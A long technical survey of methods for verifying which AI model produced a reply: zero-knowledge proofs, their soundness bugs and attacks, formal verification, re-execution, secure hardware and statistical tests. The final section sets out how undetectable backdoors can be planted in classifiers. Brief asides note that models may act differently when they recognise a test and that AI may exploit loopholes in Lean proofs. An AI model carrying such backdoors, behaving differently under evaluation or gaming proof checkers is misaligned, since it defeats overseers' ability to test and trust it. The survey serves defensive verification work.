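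*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop summary published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, mentions a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how several groups have narrowed the gap over two years. It calls real-time proofs for frontier models in the coming years increasingly plausible. FlashProve's batched speed of 110 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but each proof in the batch takes almost four minutes to arrive.

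Overhead ratios alone don't show this progress. The 2023 timings gave a ratio of 75 for a small network, and FlashProve's ratio for a model with 400 billion weights is 72. The 2023 ratio compares proving with a slow run of the network without a proof, while FlashProve's baseline is a graphics card that multiplies low-precision matrices extremely fast.

At the current overhead, proving every reply would be very expensive for a provider that already uses most of its graphics cards to serve customers. Proving one request in a hundred would raise the cost of prefill by roughly 70 to 95 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how many wrong answers less expensive checks would catch.

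The table also doesn't show how the computation needed for proving grows with long texts. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens and Attestable at about 16,000, while Gemma 4 accepts 256,000. With standard attention, a text 100 times as long needs 100 times as many multiplications by the weights, but 10,000 times as many attention scores. Proving the output of an AI agent that reads a large collection of documents or code could therefore take far more computation per token than any of the tests suggest.

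## Attacks, bugs and machine-checked verifiers

A security level such as 100 or 128 bits comes from a mathematical analysis. A verifier that someone actually runs may accept false statements far more often than the analysis suggests, for any of four reasons:

- The theorem rests on a false assumption or contains a mistake.
- The hash function that replaces the verifier's challenges lets a prover do something that a random oracle would not.
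- The circuit doesn't express the intended computation.
- The code doesn't follow the protocol.

Researchers have found examples of all four.

### Conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes

In hash-based SNARKs, FRI tests whether a table comes from a low-degree polynomial. The set of all such tables is a Reed–Solomon code. Each folding step combines a table's even part f and odd part g into f + zg, where z is the verifier's challenge. The test works only if a table far from the code stays far from it after folding. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property this requires. If enough of the combinations f + zg are close to the code, then f and g are close to it too, up to a small loss.

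It is hard to determine how far from the code a table can be before this property fails. If a cheating table differs from every valid one in at least a share δ of its entries, a random opening misses the problem with probability at most 1 − δ. Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, give the Johnson radius as a distance for which the property is proved. For a table eight times as long as the polynomial's list of coefficients, as in the earlier example with 8,192 entries, this radius is 1 − √(1/8), or about 65 percent. Each opening then provides 1.5 bits of security, so 128 bits take 86 openings.

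To get smaller proofs, many designers assumed that the property holds almost up to a distance of 7/8, which coding theorists call capacity. Each opening would then contribute 3 bits, so 43 openings would be enough.

In November 2025 this conjecture turned out to be false. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* lists six papers on the subject that came out close together, three of which disprove it. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refutes versions of it that underlie the security and efficiency of SNARKs based on FRI and three related tests, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR.

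The counterexamples do little direct damage because they lie close to capacity. Crites and Stewart propose replacing the conjectures with weaker ones that stop slightly earlier, at a limit that depends on the field's size. For a field with 2^124 elements, the limit drops from 87.5 percent to about 87.1 percent, so 43 openings would give about 127 bits of security instead of 129. An episode of the zeroknowledge.fm podcast also describes the new results as slightly degrading conjectural security.

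The gap between the security designers conjecture and what they can prove is much larger. At the Johnson radius, those 43 openings guarantee only about 64 bits. Nobody knows how to forge a proof with that little work, but it hasn't been proved impossible. A system can close the gap by doubling the number of openings, but this makes proofs larger. That is why the Ethereum Foundation's deadline for 128 proved bits is demanding, and why there is now a $1 million prize for progress on the question.

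Changing the error-correcting code might also help. Goyal and Guruswami prove nearly optimal proximity gaps for Reed–Solomon codes with random evaluation points, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves them up to capacity for codes that bundle several entries into one larger symbol. Most deployed systems use regularly spaced evaluation points and don't bundle entries, so neither result applies to them.

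A published theorem can also be wrong. In 2018 a cryptographer at Zcash, a digital currency that uses SNARKs to hide payments, found that the setup procedure in a well-known paper published a few values it should not have. Anyone who noticed could have created counterfeit coins. Zcash's developers fixed the flaw that year and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not by itself show that these proof systems are insecure. The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. The sum-check and GKR bounds don't depend on it or on any other hardness assumption, because they come from counting the roots of polynomials. SNARKs do need hardness assumptions, but their designers never derived the strength of a hash function from this hypothesis. An attacker could write the search for a hash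 collision as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have many thousands of variables, and an algorithm slightly faster than exponential in that number may still need far more than 2^128 steps.

### A false proof for a GKR-based argument

The early counterexamples to the random oracle model were schemes that researchers had designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a standard protocol that combines GKR with a commitment to a secret input. Several practical systems use this combination.

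Khovratovich and colleagues show that for every hash function, there is a circuit for which a prover can get a verifier to accept a false statement of the form "I know a secret input on which this circuit gives the output y".

GKR's first challenge picks the point at which the verifier evaluates the claimed output table, and a false table agrees with the correct one at only a few points. Normally the circuit's output is fixed before the challenge exists. But this circuit computes the hash function itself, so it can work out the commitment and the resulting challenge while it is still computing its output. It then adjusts the output so that the correct and false tables agree at the challenge point. After that, the prover only has to defend a true claim.

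The random oracle model doesn't capture the attack because no circuit can contain a random oracle. The security theorem is still correct, but it covers only circuits that have no access to the hash function. Green (2025), in *how to prove false statements part 2*, cites this as an example of how idealized models can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are insecure in practice. The interactive protocol is unaffected because no circuit can compute a challenge that the verifier hasn't picked yet.

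Khovratovich and colleagues also prove a stronger result. For any circuit C and any output y, they can build another circuit that computes the same function as C but for which the verifier accepts a proof that the output is y. A reviewer can't detect the difference by testing the circuit's outputs and would have to inspect how the circuit computes them.

The risk therefore depends on who writes the program. If a client insists on a plain circuit for a published transformer architecture, nobody can hide a hash computation in it. But on a zkVM, a stranger may supply both the program and the proof. Banning circuits that contain the hash function isn't always possible, because recursion needs them.

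In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to real-world attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That seems right for a fixed circuit that an honest party wrote, but it is less reassuring for open platforms, where attackers write contrived programs.

The simplest countermeasure is to choose a hash function that takes more layers to compute than the GKR system allows, so that a circuit can't predict the challenge. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a more general countermeasure that adds a specially designed proof of work to the transformation. They prove it secure in an extended model that can express attacks of this type, where the ordinary transformation fails. The hash functions that Jawale, Kalai and colleagues built from LWE also remain sound, but they cover GKR only for computations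 without a secret input.

Ordinary mistakes in this step have been more common. The prover must hash the statement along with its messages. If a programmer leaves part of the statement out of the hash, the prover can see the challenges and then choose a false statement to fit them. In 2023 Quang Dao and colleagues found this weakness in 36 open-source implementations of 12 different proof systems. The fix is usually a small change to what the program hashes.

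### Missing constraints

A 2024 study by Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems. Most were in circuits, and about 96 percent of the circuit bugs came from missing constraints.

If a developer forgets the range check on x − y² for the square root in a normalization layer, the circuit accepts any number y as the rounded root of x. For x = 50, it accepts 3 as well as the correct answer, 7. The prover can then use a wrong root to manipulate the rest of the computation, and the proof is still valid every time. Jinwook Kim makes the general point in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* that a missing check lets the protocol prove, with probability one, a weaker statement than intended.

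Testing rarely finds such bugs because an honest prover always supplies y = 7, with or without the check. To find one, a test has to try a wrong value that the missing check would have rejected. The opposite mistake, one constraint too many, shows up as soon as an honest prover can't produce a proof.

Xia and colleagues found an example with zkLLM. They had reworked its public code to make it faster, and they checked each new version before timing it. An unmodified run had to verify, and runs with shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate values or shortened weight files had to fail. The code passed these checks, but a proof still verified after someone changed only the values of the weights, because nothing in the code base tied the weights to the claim.

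Such a proof shows only that some set of weights of the right size produces the output. A provider could use it to pass off a cheaper or altered model as the advertised one, which the proof is supposed to rule out. The finding concerns the reworked code and isn't evidence of a flaw in zkLLM's published protocol. But the experimenters were careful and their list of tests was sensible, and those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

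A gap can also be part of the design. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing proof system for language models, points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, because the proof treats the shortened reply as complete. A medical answer would pass without its last paragraph of warnings. Sable's proof covers both the model's stopping rule and random sampling from a fixed seed.

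### A processor that was only partly verified

Formal verification is the usual response to all these problems. Researchers write the specification and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Lean's *ArkLib* describes SNARKs as ideal for this method because their security proofs are long and subtle, and a single soundness bug can be catastrophic.

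In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified the core of its zkVM, SP1 Hypercube, against the official RISC-V specification. The core consists of 62 processor instructions. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) reviewed the Lean code and found complete, correct proofs for only 51 of them.

| Type of instruction | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the others |
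| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | one theorem with contradictory conditions |
| jumps, branches and address constants | 10 | 7 | two without a theorem, one that excludes valid inputs |
| memory | 11 | 4 | six with unfinished proofs, four of which also used a wrong specification, and one without a theorem |

Because of a copying error, the theorem with contradictory conditions required the same flag to be both 0 and 1. No case satisfies that, so the theorem is true but establishes nothing, and Lean accepted it. The four wrong specifications described loading one byte where the instruction loads two or four. Alex Hicks found both kinds of error by having an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they made sense.

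The circuit for the contradictory theorem was correct, but another instruction, JALR, had a bug. JALR adds an offset to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set that bit to zero. The theorem for JALR assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, which excluded the inputs affected by the bug, those where the lowest bit of the sum is one.

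Gunton found the bug by running the standard RISC-V test suite, in which SP1 passed 62 of 64 tests. It was a completeness failure and didn't allow forgeries, since the prover crashed on the affected programs and the constraints would have rejected them anyway. An attacker might have used it to stop a service from producing proofs. The emulator, the circuit and the program that fills in the trace all contained the same mistake, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed it. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

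Each of the 51 correct theorems covers only a single step of the processor. They assume that the system links the steps correctly, that memory returns what the program stored, and that certain lookup tables are right. A proof about whole programs would have to establish all three.

### Machine-checked GKR

According to Kim, the Lean library complexitylib contains a full proof that the GKR protocol is complete and sound for circuits of additions and multiplications. Kim used a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and a circuit for a practical task, checking or updating an entry of a Merkle tree.

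For a circuit with 100 layers that each read about a million values, Kim's bound on the soundness error is (20 + 100 × 161)/|F|. That is about 2^−110 in the field Kim uses, which has nearly 2^124 elements. The bound covers the interactive protocol with a verifier who can read the input, but not commitments or the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

Kim's main concern is what an accepted output proves about the tree. A useful theorem has to show that the particular path of hashes the prover sent, from an entry to the root, is valid. The more obvious theorem shows only that the verifier almost always rejects an entry if no valid path exists. That excludes very little, because a path contains far more data than a root, so some valid path probably exists for almost any entry, even though nobody could find it. Isabelle has checked the link from circuit to protocol for the obvious theorem, while Kim proves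 the useful one on paper, building on parts that Isabelle has checked.

The paper also describes how a theorem could fail to reveal that a circuit is insecure. One constraint in the circuit ensures that each hash on the path feeds into the next. Correctly encoded inputs satisfy this constraint automatically, so a theorem restricted to them would hold with or without it. A developer could then delete the constraint, recheck the theorem successfully and have an insecure system.

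Hash-based systems are at a similar stage. zkSecurity has formalized the soundness of FRI in Lean but has not yet proved that an actual verifier program behaves like the one in the paper. Tools can now translate parts of real proving software from Rust into Lean, but not yet all of it.

Formalizing a protocol can also reveal errors in the paper that describes it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Lean exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. The paper being formalized had claimed perfect zero-knowledge for a protocol that leaks a negligible amount of information. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could write the proofs with little supervision because Lean rejects wrong proofs. People still had to read the theorem statements, and Claude built a page that showed each one next to its English version.

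### FlashProve's two verifiers

FlashProve comes closer than these projects to a verified program that a client can run. Pogorelec reports that its developers used Lean to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so they wrote a second one in C++ for everyday use, and the two gave the same result on every test proof.

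Agreement on test proofs gives weaker assurance than a theorem. An attacker would look for a malformed proof that only the C++ program accepts, and the tests may not include one. A client can avoid this risk by rerunning the check with the Lean verifier when an answer is important or the client disputes it.

The developers also don't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code describe the same system. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and the release includes a visual tool for this.

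FlashProve's prover is not formally verified. This hardly matters to the client, because soundness has to hold against any prover, even a malicious one. The provider is at greater risk, because only a correct prover keeps the weights secret. The prover has to mask every value it reveals, and the masking for one commitment covers a limited number of batches. *Sable* puts the limit at 688,127 batches, which at 24 requests per batch gives the 16 million requests that Anthropic allows. Sable's own proofs have no masking, and a provider that used such proofs for secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. A bug in FlashProve's masking could have a similar effect, and every client's verifier would still accept the proofs.

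### What remains to be trusted

With a verified verifier, the client no longer has to trust the prover or most of the verifier's code. Gunton lists what the client must still trust: the proof assistant's kernel, the specification, the tools that translate code into the proof assistant, any later step such as compilation, and the exact wording of the theorems and their assumptions. For a SNARK, the client must also trust the hash function and its use in place of random challenges, which no proof about the code can justify.

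The kernel is probably the smallest worry. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug and may have others, but an attacker would have to find one and use it in a proof that others will examine. The post also warns that AI systems may exploit loopholes, and recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. It still describes a Lean check as an important signal after those tests.

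Most of the failures in SP1's verification were in the theorem statements. Lean had checked the logic correctly, but some theorems didn't express the intended property. Unfinished proofs are easy to find because Lean marks them, but finding wrong specifications and impossible conditions requires a reader who knows what the theorem should state. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a later system for commercial language-model services, makes this reading easier by labeling every technical claim as, for example, checked in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured or still open.

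Today, a client is much more likely to get a false "valid" from a bug in a circuit or an incomplete statement than from a broken hash function or an unlucky challenge. A stated soundness error of 2^−128 covers only the risk of an unlucky challenge. Nobody has a comparable number for the other risks, though independent audits, two separately written verifiers and tests with deliberately altered weights would all reduce them.

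## Re-execution, trusted hardware and statistical tests

Proving with FlashProve that a stated model produced a reply takes about 80 times as much computation as running the model over the text once. Other methods give evidence for the same claim with a small fraction of that computation, but each requires the client either to run the model or to trust something other than cryptography, such as a chip manufacturer or a competing provider.

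### Running the model again

If the weights are public, a client can check a reply by running the model once on the prompt and reply together, instead of once per token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of generation. The client has to trust only its own hardware and its copy of the weights.

Checking an output by re-execution is difficult because an honest rerun often gives slightly different numbers. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different replies, even though the program always picked the highest-scoring token. A major cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which a graphics card adds numbers. A dishonest provider can therefore claim that rounding caused a wrong word.

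Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, measures the size of the disagreement. Many programs sample a token by adding random noise to every score and picking the highest total. If both sides generate the noise from the same seed, their totals differ only because of rounding. If the client's highest total is 7.31 and the provider picked a token with a total of 7.30, the gap of 0.01 could come from rounding, but a gap of 3 could not. The client averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

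This test distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Another shortcut, storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from several types of graphics card, the test missed the smallest changes to one model. A provider could also manipulate a few replies without changing the average much.

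*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. Standard software gave results identical to the last bit when the hardware model, software versions, parallel setup and batch size were the same. The only exceptions were some integer-quantized models whose software adds partial sums in whatever order they finish. The provider would have to record only one more number per pass, the batch size. The verifier doesn't need the same graphics card, because Cankaya's emulator reproduces the card's rounding on an ordinary processor.

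Providers can instead use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20 percent in matrix multiplication for one such set of programs.

### Fingerprints of activations

A provider can also send fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate values of its neurons. Karvonen and colleagues compute them by multiplying each token's activations by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The client reruns the model and compares its own fingerprints with the provider's. Fingerprints from two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights.

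These fingerprints show that the stated model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write a reply itself, run the stated model over it and send valid fingerprints. That would save no computation, so the method works better against cost-cutting than against manipulation.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for clients who can't run the model. The client encrypts the prompt so the provider can compute on it without reading it, and hides three test tokens at random positions. A trusted party has already computed the scores the model should give for those tokens. Rounding changed these scores by a total of at most 10.9, while one step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471.

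The extra tokens add almost no computation, but running the model on encrypted prompts takes a lot. The provider can also skip part of the work. If a 100-token prompt has three test tokens added and the provider drops one of the 103 tokens at random, it still passes with a probability of 100/103, or about 97 percent.

### Disputes between competing providers

In refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to two or more providers and gets the right answer if at least one is honest. If the providers disagree, a referee, who can be the client, finds the first step where their computations differ and carries out only that step.

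Suppose the computation has 2^20 steps, or about a million. Both providers start from the same state, and each commits to its state after every step. The referee first compares the two states at the halfway point. If they match, it searches the second half next, and otherwise it searches the first half. After 20 such comparisons, one step remains, which both providers begin in the same state but end in different states. The referee computes that step and rejects any provider whose result is wrong.

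Two traces of a neural network can agree on one neuron's value by chance even though earlier values differ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each activation with a hash of all earlier ones. If two pairs match, everything before them matches too.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute down to one operation, such as a matrix product, so the referee does only about a hundredth of the work of running the model. Honest providers must get bit-identical results, so Verde makes all hardware add numbers in the same order. This made a Llama model with about a billion weights roughly 60 percent slower on an A100. Two such runs use about 3.2 times as much compute time as one ordinary run.

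If both providers return the same wrong answer, the client sees no dispute and accepts it. A dishonest provider could arrange this by secretly owning or bribing its competitor. If the providers return different wrong answers, the referee exposes one but may accept the other. Xia and colleagues point out that no single party can verify the result publicly. Still, *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one refereed protocol is in commercial use, in an application where providers compete. Proposals for debate between AI systems have a similar structure.

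### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose contents the operator can't read or change. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operator doesn't have. When a program starts, the hardware produces an attestation, which is a hash of the loaded software signed with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program. The hash shows which model is running only if it also covers the weights or a program that checks them.

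Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown by running the same server with the protection on and off. They work for a company that specializes in this technology. With the protection on, a model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four B200 GPUs and about 3 percent on eight.

Standard software setups lost 30 to 40 percent, mainly because each command to the graphics card takes about 12 microseconds longer under encryption. A test program that sent 181 commands per token took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

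Attestation keeps the weights secret and covers the floating-point model that the provider actually serves, including its random sampling. The client must trust the manufacturers to build the chips correctly and keep the signing keys safe. Some designs also assume that nobody tampers with the machine. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to certify properties of AI models, assumes that attackers won't tap the memory connections or swap graphics cards.

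*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both place a small device between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated values are visible in the encrypted traffic. Its developers built the device for under $1,000 and extracted signing keys. With such a key, a provider could run any model outside the protected area and sign a report for the advertised one. A permanent fix requires new processors.

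*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centers are harder to attack this way. That helps against outsiders, but a dishonest provider may own the data center. Attestation is more convincing if the provider rents its machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

### Opening one random path

The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues uses commitments, as SNARKs do, but doesn't prove that every step is correct. Before the first request, someone the client trusts publishes a Merkle commitment to the correct weights. For each request:

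1. The provider runs the model, commits to the activation of every neuron and sends the output.
2. The client sends a random challenge. It selects one output neuron, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. For each neuron on this path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them.
4. The client multiplies the incoming activations by the weights, adds them up, applies the activation function and compares the result with the claimed activation.

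Suppose a neuron receives the values 2 and 4, and the committed weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Its activation should be 2.2. If the provider used a cheaper model with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, its trace contains 2.0, and the check fails.

Checking single random neurons works less well than checking a path because different models often behave almost identically in their early layers. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the input, which the client knows.

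On an RTX 3090 card, committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds, about 67,000 times as long. Reading the model's 14 gigabytes of weights takes this card about 15 milliseconds, so the commitment adds at most about 40 percent to the running time. The client checked the opened path in 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for the zkLLM proof. The path data take up about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the zkLLM proof, and reveal some of the weights.

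The speed comes from replacing a cryptographic guarantee with an assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. Under this assumption, if two models give sufficiently different outputs for a query, their activations almost always differ by at least a certain amount. Let ε₁ be the probability that this fails, and ε₂ the probability that a random path misses a difference of that size. A provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace then escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

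Anchuri and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing pairs of similar models. They fed activations from a layer of one model through the other model's weights and measured how far the result was from the other model's own activations. A distance of zero would mean no separation.

- Two image classifiers both recognized dogs, but one had learned to distinguish them from cats and the other from squirrels. Over 176,100 random paths, the lowest average separation was 0.070.
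- The chat version of Llama-2-7B differs from the base version by about 5 percent in its weights. On 25 texts, the separation rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

They also tried to forge traces for Llama. One attack searched for inputs that would reproduce a desired output, and the separation never fell below 0.373 in about 3.5 million path tests. Another swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match, which brought the separation down to 0.031.

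These numbers are only indirect evidence, because the client doesn't know the honest activations and so can't measure this separation. It can only check whether the provider's values fit the committed weights. If a forger ran the correct model on a different prompt, the separation could be large in every layer, but the client's check would fail only where the path reaches the real input. The experiments also didn't include a quantized copy of the same model, which a provider would be likely to use to save money.

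The protocol is weak against a provider that changes very little, such as one that runs the correct model but raises the score of one token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the false score, and paths that start elsewhere pass the check. Catching the change with 95 percent probability would take about 96,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that one path can't guarantee a better detection rate than one divided by the width of the widest layer, and they leave security against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

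In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) combine random checks with proofs. The provider commits to the values at the boundaries between chunks of the model, then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and a random selection of the others. Because the last chunk is always proved, the provider can't simply raise one token's score. In a test with Llama-2-70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 21 minutes on a server without graphics cards. The client checked the proof in 46 seconds without needing the weights.

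A single false chunk among the other 161 has a 3 in 161, or 1.9 percent, chance of being selected. If the provider keeps cheating in the same way, 37 audits have a 50 percent chance of catching it, and 160 audits have a 95 percent chance. A single manipulated reply gets only one audit. The selection must come from outside the provider, because a provider that derived it from a hash could retry until the selection missed the false chunk. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

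### When a proof is cheaper than re-running

The table lists the extra computation needed to check one reply, where 1 is the computation needed to run the model over the text once. In the figure for two providers, generating the reply also counts as one run.

| Method | Extra computation | Possible with secret weights | What the client must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-running | 1 for every client who checks | no | its own hardware |
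| Two providers and a referee | about 2.2 | only if both providers have them | at least one of the providers |
| Attestation | 0.01–0.03 if set up well | yes | the chip manufacturers and whoever has access to the machine |
| Opening a random path | up to 0.4 | reveals some of them | trace separation |
| Full proof | about 80 | yes | the cryptography and its implementation |

If n clients each rerun the model, they do n runs in total. Generating a proof takes as much compute as 80 runs, but it happens only once, and each client then verifies the proof. If verification takes a fraction v of the compute for a run, the two approaches use the same total compute at n = 80/(1 − v). When v is close to zero, rerunning therefore takes less compute until about 80 independent clients want to check the same reply. For an unbatched FlashProve proof, with an overhead of about 450, the threshold is about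 450 clients. Most chatbot replies have one reader, far fewer than the thousands of computers that check each Ethereum block.

Only clients who trust nobody else's check count toward n. If a thousand of them trust the same auditor, one rerun is enough.

However, verifying a FlashProve proof can cost more than running the model. Its batched proofs take 9.3 seconds of H100 time, which implies about 0.12 seconds for a plain run, or 0.01 cents at $3 per hour. Verification takes 21 seconds on one processor core, or about 0.02 cents at an assumed 3 cents per core-hour. At these prices, a proof would never pay off if clients could rerun the model as cheaply as the provider. With the subsecond verification that Attestable reports, the break-even point would be close to 80 clients.

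Few clients can rerun a large model that cheaply. If a client rents one H100 and spends five minutes starting it and loading the weights, that costs 25 cents before the first check, while a batched proof costs about 0.8 cents. Rerunning is then cheaper only if the client checks more than about 30 replies in one session. The client also has to trust the company that rents out the card.

Because of nondeterminism, checking by re-running adds computation even for replies that nobody checks. If exact reproducibility slows the service by 20 percent and clients check one reply in 100, every 100 replies require the equivalent of 20 extra runs plus one rerun. Proving one reply takes the equivalent of 80 runs, so re-running reduces the added computation only by a factor of about four. Recording the batch size, as Cankaya proposes, would avoid most of the 20 percent slowdown.

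If the weights are secret, clients can't rerun the model, so the break-even calculation doesn't apply. The provider could give the weights to an auditor, who would rerun the model once for each selected reply on behalf of all clients. Clients would then have to trust the auditor's report, and the provider would have to trust the auditor not to leak the weights.

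## What a proof of execution says about an AI output

Re-running a model, attesting its hardware and proving its execution all give evidence that a stated model produced a stated reply. With a proof, one can write out exactly what the client learns:

*The prover knows weights w that match the commitment c, and running the architecture M with weights w on the input x gives the output y.*

The client knows M, c, x and y, but not the weights w. Barring bugs or broken cryptography, a valid proof shows that no cheaper model wrote the reply and that nobody changed it afterward. Because the commitment c fixes the weights, two replies with valid proofs for the same c come from the same weights, even if they are a year apart.

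Several similar claims don't follow:

- The output y may still be false, unsafe, biased or useless, because none of these properties appears in the statement.
- The weights w may not belong to the model that the public calls by a certain name. If a provider commits to a weaker model with the same architecture from the start, all of its proofs will be valid.
- The input x may not be what the user typed. Chatbots usually put the provider's own instructions in front of the user's message, and these could tell the model to recommend the provider's products. The client notices only if it can see all of x. If the instructions are secret, the proof can refer to a fixed commitment to them, so the client can tell whether they have changed but not what they are.

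"Correct" can mean that a model was run faithfully or that its answer is right. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which converts a DeepSeek model into a provable version, covers how to verify the correctness of inference when the owner won't reveal the weights. Correctness there means that the provider carried out the model's calculations faithfully. Slides from an MIT course use a stronger claim, f_θ(x) = f*(x), where f_θ is the model, x is the input and f* gives the right answer. A proof of execution establishes only that the output y equals f_θ(x).

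### Counting with a program and with a language model

The formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, from the sum-check example, has three satisfying assignments. Suppose a program counts them by trying all eight assignments, and someone has proved that this program returns the right count for every formula. A proof that the program returned 3 then also proves that the count is 3.

Suppose a user asks a language model the same question, and it answers 4. The provider can attach a valid proof, because the model did answer 4. If the model had answered 3, the provider could have attached an equally valid proof, so the user learns nothing about the count from the proof.

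The two cases differ in what people knew about the program before it ran. A theorem about the counting program covers every input, and the proof of execution adds the result for this particular one. The language model has at best a measured accuracy on some set of test questions.

A proof of execution can therefore replace a missing certificate if someone has a correct program that is fast enough to run. Trying all the possibilities is also correct for a formula with 100 variables, but it would take 10^30 steps, which nobody can run. If the only program for a task is the model itself, a proof of execution can't replace the certificate.

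Some tasks can move from one group to the other. The model could write a counting program and a formal proof that the program is correct, instead of answering the question itself. A proof checker would check that proof, and a zkVM would prove the program's execution. The client could then rely on the count without knowing which model wrote the program. This works only for tasks with an exact specification.

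### Uses for evaluators, customers and regulators

Knowing which model answered is still valuable to some people. Constantin lists three uses that Anthropic sees for FlashProve.

Proofs could let independent evaluators confirm that they are testing the model that the provider serves to customers. Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 test prompts and receives valid proofs for commitment c. A customer who later receives a valid proof for the same c knows that the reply came from the model that was tested. Without proofs, the provider could give evaluators a more cautious version. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, also prove the test results themselves. But all the proofs remain valid even if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, since the weights are the same in both situations.

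With a proof of execution, customers of routing services, which pass each request to one of several models, could check that they got the model they paid for. The router might otherwise substitute a cheaper model, or one trained to imitate the expensive one. Customers don't have to trust the router, only the commitment that the model's developer published. That commitment has to cover the quantized version of the model that the proof is about.

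Regulators could use proofs to check that a provider's chips serve only approved models, but this is harder than checking a single reply, because a proof covers only the reply it comes with. Even a million valid proofs wouldn't rule out another model running on other chips. To do that, the regulator would also have to account for the rest of the computing time on the provider's chips.

### Backdoors in a committed model

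Evaluators and regulators who approve a set of weights assume that their tests would reveal serious defects. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this assumption can be wrong. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then secretly sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the classifier always approves them.

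The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a small network that checks whether the least significant digits of the application form a valid signature on the rest, and overrides the decision if they do. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, so the two perform equally well in any test. Someone who has seen several doctored applications still can't doctor a new one.

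An expert who reads the weights might notice the signature check. In the second construction, which prevents this, the company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but hides a pattern in the random numbers. Even someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers could find the pattern only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights, but nobody has proved it for the way companies train large language models.

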